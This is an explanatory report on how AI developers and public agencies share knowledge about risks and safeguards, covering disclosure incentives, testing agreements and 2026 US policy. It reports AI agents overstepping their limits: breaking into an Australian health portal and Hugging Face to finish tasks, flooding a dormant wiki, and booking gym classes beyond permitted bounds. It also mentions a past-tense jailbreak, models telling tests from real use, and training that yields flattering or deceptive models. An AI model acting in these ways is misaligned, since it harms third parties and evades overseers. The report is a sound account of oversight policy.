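# How knowledge of building safer AI passes between developers and public agencies

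## What public agencies need to know about AI systems, and who knows it

A few private firms, the developers, build the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Developers also hold most of the practical knowledge about how the models go wrong and about safeguards, the technical or organisational measures that lower the risk from a model. Governments have set up public agencies to examine the models and, in some places, to enforce rules on them. The agencies need the developers' knowledge to do this work well. Knowledge transfer is the movement of usable knowledge about risks and safeguards between developers and agencies, in either direction.

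In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, knew of a security hole in an Australian government server at least four weeks before the government did. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally on a task about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a reconstruction from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August and first emailed the agency on 10 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that without the email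 the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Services Australia lacked a fact about how a system fails. Agencies also need to know what a system can do, which safeguards work, what they cost, and how people build them. Different people hold these five kinds of knowledge, and a route that brings an agency one kind may be useless for another.

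The developer is the first to learn what a system can do, because it has the model before anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to guide, notes that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. An agency can learn a good deal by running its own tests if the developer provides the model. The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could see the underlying ability. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. The agency may therefore know more than the firm about some questions,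 such as how useful a model would be in a cyberattack.

Most evidence of failures is in the developer's own logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no agency has records like that. Outsiders occasionally report a failure before the developer does. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction of an episode in which OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees said they had known of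 it for weeks. The researchers could reconstruct the episode because the agents had written on a public website with an edit history, evidence that outsiders would not have for a failure inside a closed test environment.

Failures in everyday use are easier to learn about. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, published a notice about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) took the facts from a news report published the day before.

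Developers and public agencies have access to different evidence on which safeguards work. Anyone with access to a model can show that a safeguard fails. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Measuring how often the same safeguard holds, across ordinary conversations and real attempts at misuse, requires usage records, which the developer has. Developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, and Bengio and colleagues list the limited evidence on real-world effectiveness as one of the main difficulties for policymakers. An agency that relies on outside testing alone will find many failures but have little idea how much they matter in practice.

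Developers hold nearly all the information about what safety measures cost. Content filters need extra computing power, and stronger safeguards can make a model less useful. An agency that doesn't know these costs cannot tell whether a firm could easily meet a demand or would have to abandon a product, and it has to take the firm's word when the firm calls a measure unaffordable. Some figures do occasionally become public. OpenAI said in the autumn of 2026 that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, with around 7,000 dedicated GPUs (the chips that run AI models), to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Medicare one. That is roughly three dollars per GPU-hour if the chips account for the whole bill, so an official could at least check the figure against market prices. Kwon also told the inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power now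 went to improving alignment (getting models to do what people intend). That figure, which Information Age also reported, is much harder to use because it depends on what the company counts as alignment.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The standard method for making a model helpful and harmless is to have people rate its answers, then train it further towards the answers they prefer. This method is public. Its best-known defect, also public, is that relying too heavily on human approval can produce a model that flatters or deceives its users. A published description is less likely to convey how an experienced engineer notices this problem developing in a particular training run, and what the engineer then adjusts. Filtering dangerous material out of training data is difficult in a similar way, because filters make mistakes and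 the same text can be harmful in one setting and useful in another.

The people with this experience work mostly at the developers. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel writes that the expertise for governing frontier technologies is "almost entirely" in the firms under regulation, and suggests that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate novel risks. An agency would struggle to build this expertise from scratch because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year. Tacit knowledge therefore reaches agencies mainly through hiring and secondment.

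### What developers leave undisclosed

Information asymmetry means that one party knows relevant facts that another does not. Bengio and colleagues treat it as one of the four main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained their models on, what safety problems came up during development and how the models performed on internal tests. They keep much of this private and usually say little about training data in particular, including where they got it and how they processed it.

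Developers have legitimate reasons for some of their secrecy about training data, including intellectual property, competitive position and the security of the model. Secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Recent research indicates that a developer can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering the training data. An agency concerned with safety would want to know whether a given developer did this, and how thoroughly. Without information about the data, it can only question the finished model, and may miss knowledge that ought to be absent.

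The idea that public bodies need to see how AI systems are developed is older than most of the agencies that now try to do so. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for registration and reporting requirements to give regulators "visibility" into frontier development, along with monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry. Part of the argument was that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so they may surprise the developer too.

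That point limits what disclosure can achieve. Bengio and colleagues write that developers still cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so clean test results may mislead even the developer. An agency that demands answers on such matters will get a guess or an admission of ignorance. It needs to work out early whether the developer has the answer, in which case disclosure can supply it, or whether neither of them does, in which case research is needed.

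### Which agencies can compel an answer

A public agency can ask a developer to share its knowledge, or demand it if a law gives the agency that power. The US AI testing agency can only ask. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. The next administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Five leading US developers have agreed to give it access to models before release, but it has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Neither developers nor the rest of the federal government are legally required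 to listen to it, a weakness that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* focuses on.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body for testing and research, also depends on consent. It has almost six times the US centre's funding and, in Transformer's assessment, more influence over the rest of its government.

A regulator is a public agency with legal power to demand information, set requirements or impose penalties. The EU AI Office and US state authorities are regulators, while CAISI and UK AISI are not. The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, which places binding duties on them concerning transparency, copyright and safety. The Office can compel firms within the terms of the Act, and US state authorities can do so under their own statutes. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency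 requirements for developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A statute can require a firm to hand over test results and incident reports, but it cannot put an engineer's experience into writing or obtain facts that the firm has not yet noticed.

### From knowledge to a safer system

Knowledge makes a system safer only after four steps: a firm or an agency learns something, the agency understands it, the agency acts on it or passes it to someone who can, and the system changes. The process can fail at any step, and the Medicare case shows difficulties at all four.

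OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the breach. The company was reviewing its training incidents at the time because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If that attack had not come to light, the review might have happened much later. The Australian government's systems did not detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After learning of the breach, OpenAI waited about four more weeks before it wrote to anyone. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

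The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and rated the impact as "low". The rating was defensible as a judgement about the server, since OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had reached patient records. But the incident was also evidence about an AI system, because the agent had hacked a government website to complete a research task. A cybersecurity team checking for stolen data had no particular reason to dwell on that.

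Australia has a body for that second question, an AI Safety Institute that opened in early 2026. It heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email, when a minister's office texted Services Australia to ask whether anyone had told the institute. Information Age reports that the office wanted the institute told "as we will get asked when they were advised".

The portal was the first system to change. The agency received no notice until 83 of the 88 days between the breach and its closure had passed, so even a much quicker response in Canberra would have saved little time. Kwon gave the inquiry OpenAI's own assurance that it had begun to notify affected parties immediately and would add monitoring during the training of new models.

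The second link can also fail when an agency receives plenty of material. Von Knebel describes "information capture", in which firms overwhelm a regulator with complex submissions or share only selected evidence. If the agency cannot check the claims or consult anyone else, it ends up understanding the matter as the firm presents it.

In Washington the third link has been the weak point. The US centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but Transformer found little sign that the evaluation influenced the decision. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This left other agencies and the public with fewer ways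 to learn what its testers had found.

Knowledge also passes from agencies to developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published test documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre, CAISI. Knowledge passes through fewer steps in this direction, because the agency's own testers already understand the vulnerabilities they found and can report them directly to the people able to repair the model. The developer still decides whether to make the repair, and CAISI described the aim of its own agreements as "voluntary product improvements". A vulnerability's inclusion in a developer's published list shows that the developer received the finding, but the developer is the first to know whether it has been fixed.

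## How bargaining gets firms to reveal what they know

An agency that cannot compel a developer to share what it knows has to give it a reason to do so. Even a regulator depends on goodwill for anything it did not know to ask about. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) looks for such reasons in how American regulators dealt with tobacco, chemical, car and investment firms. It models these dealings as an information game in which each firm chooses whether to stay silent or tell the regulator what the industry knows. Agencies face a similar difficulty with AI, which the article does not discuss, because the party that knows most about a risk would also bear the cost of a rule against it.

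### Why silence suits an industry

A regulation usually binds every firm in a sector, so when one asbestos manufacturer tells the government about the hazards of its product, the others can expect stricter rules too. Even if a firm leaves a testing programme, the agency still knows that a hazard or a cheap remedy exists, which helps it design and defend tougher requirements later. Each firm therefore has an interest in its competitors' silence as well as its own.

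Staying silent takes a firm almost no effort, because it normally requires no action, but getting every firm to stay silent is hard. Unlike a campaign for cleaner air, which only needs enough people to contribute, an industry's silence fails if a single firm talks. Coglianese and colleagues call this a problem of "collective inaction". They add that firms may avoid learning about remedies, since ignorance protects them from pressure to make expensive changes.

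The simplest version of the game has two firms, A and B, in identical positions. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Equal payoffs | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A reveals** | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

Shared silence is the best result for both firms. The worst position is that of a firm that kept quiet while the other talked. Coglianese and colleagues expect silence to hold here, because each firm can see that the other prefers it too. They do not calculate how much confidence this takes, but the answer follows from the table. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will reveal:

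- If A stays silent, it expects 10(1 − p) + 0p = 10 − 10p.
- If A reveals, it expects 8(1 − p) + 6p = 8 − 2p.

Revealing is better for a firm when 8 − 2p is greater than 10 − 10p, or when p, the probability that its competitor reveals, is above 1/4. A firm should therefore keep quiet if it is 80% sure that its competitor will stay silent, but talk if it is only 70% sure.

A regulator can lower the threshold with a small reward. If a firm that reveals alone receives an extra 1, its payoff rises from 8 to 9, and A expects 9 − 3p from revealing. That is more than the 10 − 10p it expects from staying silent once p is above 1/7, or about 14%. A penalty of the same size on a firm that stayed silent while the other revealed would lower the threshold only to 2/9, or about 22%. The reward has more effect because A thinks B will probably stay silent, which is when the reward applies.

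With a reward of 3, a firm that reveals alone gets 11, more than it would get if both stayed silent. Each firm should therefore reveal, no matter what it expects the other to do. Both then reveal and end up with 6, and the regulator pays nothing because neither firm revealed alone. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and prosecutors create the same situation when they offer a deal to the first conspirator who confesses.

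Firms can discourage each other from talking by punishing those that do. Coglianese and colleagues describe retribution that ranges from angry phone calls to expulsion from the trade association. A former vice president of a large retail company told them that, after the company cooperated with regulators, competitors occasionally tried to hold up its construction projects. If retribution lowers a lone revealer's payoff from 8 to 6, A should talk only if it thinks the chance that B will talk is above 2/5. An agency can prevent much of this retribution by keeping its source confidential, which is one reason Coglianese and colleagues prefer phone calls and private meetings to public hearings.

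### Finding the firm that gains from talking

Firms are rarely in identical positions. In the next table, firm B would gain more than firm A by revealing alone, and A would lose more than B if both revealed.

| Unequal payoffs | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **A reveals** | 8, 0 | 4, 6 |

B should now reveal what it knows, whether or not A does. If A stays silent, B gets 11 by revealing instead of 10, and if A reveals, B gets 6 instead of 0. A can work this out, so it reveals too and gets 4 instead of 0. The regulator has offered nothing, and both firms are worse off than if both had stayed silent.

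With these payoffs, A should talk if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. Two firms that would both prefer silence may therefore talk because each suspects the other has something to gain from it.

In the 1970s, the makers of aerosol products tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) propellants, gases that damage the ozone layer. As consumers turned against aerosols, the S.C. Johnson Wax Company announced that it would remove CFCs from all its products. It had developed a water-based alternative two decades earlier, and few of its aerosols still contained CFCs, so a ban would hurt it less than its competitors and might give it a temporary advantage. Its announcement showed government officials that a ban was feasible. The ban followed, though the article does not establish how much the announcement contributed.

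Regulators look for firms in S.C. Johnson's position. A rule that adds ten dollars to a firm's cost per unit can help that firm if it adds twenty to its competitors' costs, unless higher prices lead customers to buy much less. Firms that expect regulation anyway may talk to regulators to influence the details. For example, large makers of dietary supplements shared information with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because they hoped new rules would stop irresponsible firms from selling adulterated products. An agency can find out what each firm has at stake by announcing early that it is considering a rule and watching how strongly they react.

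Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for these existing differences before creating new ones with rewards and penalties. A demand backed by a threat makes the relationship adversarial, which is hard to reverse. They make an exception for urgent problems and for industries where the regulator sees little chance of finding a cooperative firm.

Firms are more likely to stay silent if they face the same choice with each other repeatedly. Suppose A and B share a new secret every year, and both reveal everything from then on if either one talks. B gains 1 in the year it talks (11 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later year (6 instead of 10), so it should stay silent if it values a payoff next year at more than a fifth of the same payoff today, as almost any firm would. Repeated dealings with the regulator have the opposite effect, because a firm that will need the agency to believe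 it on other matters has a reason to volunteer unwelcome information occasionally.

### Employees as a separate source

The people who collect and analyse a firm's information have their own interests. Silence mainly benefits the firm, while an employee may care more about the harm or about staying on good terms with officials. An agency can therefore learn from people inside a firm even if every firm in the industry prefers to stay silent.

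An employee who talks to a regulator risks losing their job and struggling to find another in the same industry, so protection often matters more than payment. When the FDA was preparing to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, its commissioner, David Kessler, had his staff track down current and former employees of the cigarette companies. After promising confidentiality, investigators usually needed only to appeal to the informants' sense of civic duty. One informant confirmed that the technology to make nicotine-free tobacco existed. An agency can also protect informants by using a fact only after a second source has confirmed it, so that the company cannot trace the leak. Some laws also forbid employers from punishing employees who report to a regulator.

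A tip can be valuable even if it proves little by itself, because an agency with the legal power to demand information still has to know roughly what exists before it can demand it. In 2003 an insider told New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, about suspicious trading in mutual funds. The federal securities regulator then knew which records to order the funds to produce.

### The ratchet effect

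The information game treats disclosure as a single decision, but a firm also has to think about what the agency will demand next year. The ratchet effect occurs when firms hide what they can do because showing it leads to stricter demands later.

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in workplaces and planned economies. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies from 1931 onwards that documented workers holding back output. In a planned economy, a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one next time. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) modelled a planner who rewards a firm over two periods without knowing how productive it is. The planner sets the second period's terms after seeing the first period's output. A highly productive firm earns more if the planner thinks it is probably less productive,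 so it has a reason to underproduce at the start. The planner can still get productive firms to reveal their ability, but may have to offer a higher reward per unit in the first period than it would if there were no second period.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) applied the idea to a regulator that can observe a firm's costs but cannot tell whether low costs come from natural efficiency or hard work. Once the regulator knows the firm's exact efficiency, it can set second-year terms that leave the firm no surplus. The firm can avoid this by letting its first-year costs rise slightly to look less efficient. Near the firm's best first-year choice, a small change in costs barely affects its first-year profit, while its second-year gain grows in proportion to the deception. Firms at every level of efficiency face this temptation. Laffont and Tirole proved that,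 if efficiency can take any value within a range, no first-year incentive scheme will lead every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

The effect can be large even for a modest safeguard. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If it tells the agency how well the filter works, the agency will make it a permanent duty, which will cost the developer 2 a year from next year. Take a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that the firm values a cost one year away at 90% of the same cost today. The cost of disclosure in present value is then:

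2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18

If the agency promises to wait an extra five years before imposing the duty, the cost falls to 18 × 0.9⁵, or about 10.6. The promise is worth about 7.4 to a firm that fully believes it, and about 3.7 to a firm that thinks there is a 50% chance the agency will keep its word.

Laffont and Tirole's reason for doubt is that an administration cannot bind its successors. The US testing centre has had three names since 2023, so a developer might well wonder who will honour a five-year commitment. An agency that keeps its word may have to defend leaving a known safeguard out of its rules. If an accident in the second year harmed people whom the filter would have protected, the agency would face intense and partly justified pressure to break its promise.

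In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could bind itself would do best to promise not to use what it learned in the first year. The promise makes firms more candid, but the regulator then has to leave useful knowledge unused. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* describes a related trade-off between getting government officials to make the best use of the information they have and giving them a reason to gather it.

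An expiry date may be a better offer than a delay. A filter requirement that starts next year and ends after five years costs the developer about 7.4, compared with 10.6 for a permanent one that starts five years late. The public also gets the protection five years sooner. The developer still has to trust that nobody will renew the rule, but renewal would at least require a new decision and a fresh look at whether the filter works.

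Expiry dates suit AI because safeguards can become obsolete quickly. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that new models make the filter useless, and the duty ends when that happens. The effective discount factor then falls to 0.72, and the cost of disclosure falls from 18 to about 5.1. The developer doesn't get this reduction if the duty continues after the filter becomes useless.

An agency can also avoid relying on trust by giving the developer a benefit immediately. For the developer, a reward worth 7.4 today is as good as a completely believable promise of a five-year delay. This matches Freixas and colleagues' finding that a planner may have to pay more at the start to learn what a firm can do.

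### Arrow's paradox

The American economist Kenneth Arrow described another obstacle in 1962. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it the buyer no longer needs to pay. Suppose a developer offers an agency a new way to detect misuse and wants faster security clearances for its staff in return. If the agency agrees without seeing the method, it may get something trivial in exchange. If it asks to see the method first, the developer has to trust it to speed up the clearances afterward. Both sides can foresee the problem, so they may fail to make a trade that would benefit them both.

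A company's earlier disclosure can count for little in a later negotiation. The tobacco company Liggett made a deal to release documents that showed how the industry had covered up the hazards of smoking. It then sought special treatment in the negotiations over the US states' lawsuits, partly on the basis of that disclosure. Liggett did not get an exemption, largely because the other companies united against it.

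A firm that shares a safety technique has paid to develop it, but competitors can use it for free. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) calls this the "appropriability problem" and suggests patents with compulsory licensing at modest royalties, so that the inventor earns something and everyone can use the technique. This would work for a method that a patent can describe, but it would do little for tacit knowledge or for a discovery that a popular safeguard fails.

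An agency can also decide in advance what it will offer for a whole category of information. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this when it offered a five-year amnesty to firms that had not submitted studies of toxic substances as the law required. A firm knew what it would get for handing over an old study, whatever the study contained, and the EPA did not have to judge the contents first. Companies submitted 11,000 studies that the legal duty to report had failed to bring in. Some said they had withheld the material only because the rules were unclear, so the figure does not measure deliberate concealment. The drawback of setting terms in advance is that the agency gives the same relief for a useless study as for an important one.

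The two sides can also trade information that neither has yet. The EPA reportedly offered livestock farms amnesty for any air pollution violations that new monitoring equipment might uncover, if they let it collect the data. A developer and an agency could make a similar agreement about the results of a future test. Since the developer wouldn't know the results when it agreed, it couldn't select the flattering ones in advance.

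### What an agency can offer or threaten

A testing agency can offer to share its expertise on its own authority, but it will usually need a legislature or another department for the other offers below.

| Offer | What the developer gains | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Skilled testers find weaknesses that its own staff missed | The agency has to employ such people first |
| Speed | Faster security clearances and regulatory decisions | Haste can weaken the review |
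| Procurement | Priority when government buys AI systems | Other departments control most purchases |
| Tax credits | Cheaper safety research, or more customers for certified systems | Firms may claim credit for work they would have done anyway |
| Lighter duties | Fewer inspections, simpler compliance or relief from penalties | The public gives up some protection |

Expertise is an unusual thing for an agency to offer because the agency loses nothing by sharing it and may learn something. A developer that wants more findings like those UK AISI gave OpenAI and Anthropic has a reason to give the testers better access. The agency can also tell firms about its plans, which is information they value. One corporate vice president told Coglianese and colleagues that staff in the company's Washington office were almost "joined at the hip" with EPA officials.

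Procurement and tax credits could matter to firms with little interest in free testing. Arbel proposes rewarding developers that show leadership in safety with priority in federal purchasing, quicker clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data. He also wants a tax credit for safety research, and argues that even rich companies might respond to it because it would affect where they spend the next dollar. To show that safety teams can lose out, he notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but later left the team with 1% or 2%.

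The main objection to the tax credit, which Arbel acknowledges, is that officials may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. He thinks firms would be unlikely to devise elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy. But a firm could just claim the credit for research it already planned, and the government would pay without getting any extra research. For an agency that wants knowledge, a credit makes more sense if the firm has to share its results.

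Lighter duties are the incentive with the longest record. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts employers with strong safety records from regular inspections if they first pass a thorough review. OSHA learns how the best firms manage hazards and can use that knowledge to look for problems elsewhere. Arbel reports that injury rates at participating sites are about 50% below industry averages. Since OSHA admits only employers with good records, the difference cannot show how much the programme itself improved safety.

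An agency gives up less by threatening a firm than by rewarding it, if it never has to carry out the threat. When the FDA became interested in tobacco, it had no authority to inspect cigarette factories. The chief executive of Philip Morris still agreed to show its officials around one, most likely hoping to prevent or soften regulation. Nobody on the FDA's team had been inside a tobacco factory before.

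An agency can also threaten to write a costly rule based on whatever information it has. Firms may then supply better information to get a more sensible rule. This threat has two weaknesses. If the agency backs down, it will find firms harder to persuade next time. And because a more sensible rule benefits the whole industry, each firm may wait for another to supply the information.

Agencies without legal powers can make only smaller threats, such as replying more slowly or inviting a firm to fewer important meetings. These threats matter only to firms that value the contact. Any agency will find it difficult to punish a firm for silence, because the firm may have nothing to share.

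### How well the model fits AI developers

Coglianese and colleagues say that the lessons of the two-firm game extend to many firms, but the number of firms matters a great deal. Suppose that the payoffs are those in the equal-payoff table, that one talker is enough to end the silence, and that firms decide independently. With two firms, each should talk if it sees more than a 25% chance that the other will. With five firms, the threshold falls to about 7% for each competitor, and with twenty firms to about 1.5%. A group as small as the five developers that have testing agreements with the US centre can therefore keep quiet more easily than a large industry. Its members can also make a good guess at who talked, so an agency's promise of confidentiality offers less protection.

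Playing developers off against one another works only for facts that several of them know, such as what a safeguard costs or whether a common training method produces deceptive models. OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach were in its own logs, so no competitor could have revealed them. When a failure happens inside one company, the only other people who can disclose it are employees and any outsiders who noticed something.

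Leading developers may gain from strict rules, as S.C. Johnson could from a CFC ban. A company that already pays for extensive monitoring would lose little if monitoring became compulsory, while a smaller competitor might struggle to afford it. Commercial advantage or sincere concern about the risks could explain why some developers' staff argued for reporting requirements in 2023. Coglianese and colleagues accept that favouring one firm can serve the public if the firm gives up valuable information in return.

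The agency can limit the harm from such a bargain by requiring all developers to achieve a set result, rather than to use the leader's own method. Requiring that method would give the leader an advantage over everyone else, while requiring a result lets competitors look for cheaper ways to achieve it. The agency should also remember that a leading developer has the most reason to recommend safeguards it can already afford.

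Firms find it harder to keep information to themselves when staff move between them. An engineer who changes employers takes know-how along, so more firms hold the same facts and any of them might disclose them. Former employees also have less to fear from the company they left. Staff who know about an incident may still keep quiet, as some OpenAI employees apparently did about the German wiki episode until outsiders exposed it. Where only a handful of companies do the most advanced work, an engineer known for talking to officials may have few other places to work.

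The weakest assumption in Coglianese and colleagues' model is that a firm either discloses truthfully and fully or says nothing. They acknowledge that this leaves out selective and slanted accounts, but argue that the basic problem is still getting firms to say something accurate against their own interests. And even an honest developer cannot disclose what it does not know about its own AI models.

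A reward may not secure full disclosure if a firm can give a partial account instead. In the equal-payoff table, if B stays silent, full disclosure lowers A's payoff from 10 to 8, and a reward of 3 raises it to 11. Suppose a partial account lowers A's payoff only to 9. If the agency cannot tell the difference and pays the same reward, A gets 12. A larger reward would not help, since it would raise both figures equally. If A loses the reward of 3 whenever the agency detects a partial account, full disclosure becomes the better choice only when the agency detects more than a third of partial accounts.

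An agency needs expertise to detect misleading answers, and Kessler's team at the FDA initially lacked it. "When the company gave us answers, we had no way to challenge them," he recalled. Coglianese and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, because a firm is more likely to be honest if it knows others will check its account. If an agency can test a developer's model itself, it has a source of information that does not depend on what firms choose to say.

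## Choosing between voluntary agreements and legal powers

Whether an agency asks a developer for knowledge or demands it by law affects how much the agency learns. An engineer who helps testers willingly will answer a follow-up question, explain a strange result and perhaps mention a problem that nobody asked about. A company that receives a legal demand tends to pass it to its lawyers, who supply only what it covers. But a demand can also get information from a developer that would rather not share it, and that developer may have the most important facts.

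Voluntary agreements are much faster to set up than legal powers. The US testing centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, the year after its founding. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to demand information from providers of general-purpose models became enforceable more than five years later, on 2 August 2026. Once a law is in force, however, it can work faster than an agreement, because it can require a response within hours, while a developer that has only agreed to cooperate can respond more slowly.

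### The US testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, the institute's parent body, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the two companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute would work with them on ways to measure and reduce risks, and planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. In exchange for early access, the companies got free expert testing. The announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no penalty for a company that withheld a model.

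The centre later renegotiated both agreements under the Trump administration. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Developers had already been providing models for its evaluations without the threat of a penalty.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies the leading role and left the testing centre's parent department to be consulted. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

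1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

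Developers gained a say in who gets early access, along with protection for their intellectual property and secrets. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing. The government gained a period of access to the most capable models before anyone else outside the developer had them.

The length of that time was negotiated. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The 30 days in the signed order are a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model two days before its partners receive it still complies, and testers who need three weeks have to negotiate for them.

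Officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not publish it. Semafor pointed out that companies that were not at the meeting might have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were building would be covered.

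The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Early testing would be especially useful for these models because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Another weakness is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody with technical expertise outside the process able to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. However, an extra assessor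 would use up some of the 30 days, and the developer would have to trust one more organisation with an unreleased model.

The Next Web noted that a company could opt out of the review, but in practice refusing may be risky. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes two interventions that summer. In mid-June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and officials approved each partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk.

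A developer that cooperates because it fears an export order may behave much like one that is legally required to, giving officials what they ask for but volunteering little. It also lacks the protection of a statute that sets out what the government can demand and how to appeal. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting and called for clear, public rules to replace the White House's changing instructions. The US government may therefore be getting the models it wants but losing some of the candour that makes voluntary arrangements worth having.

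### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to do the same, and appoints an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

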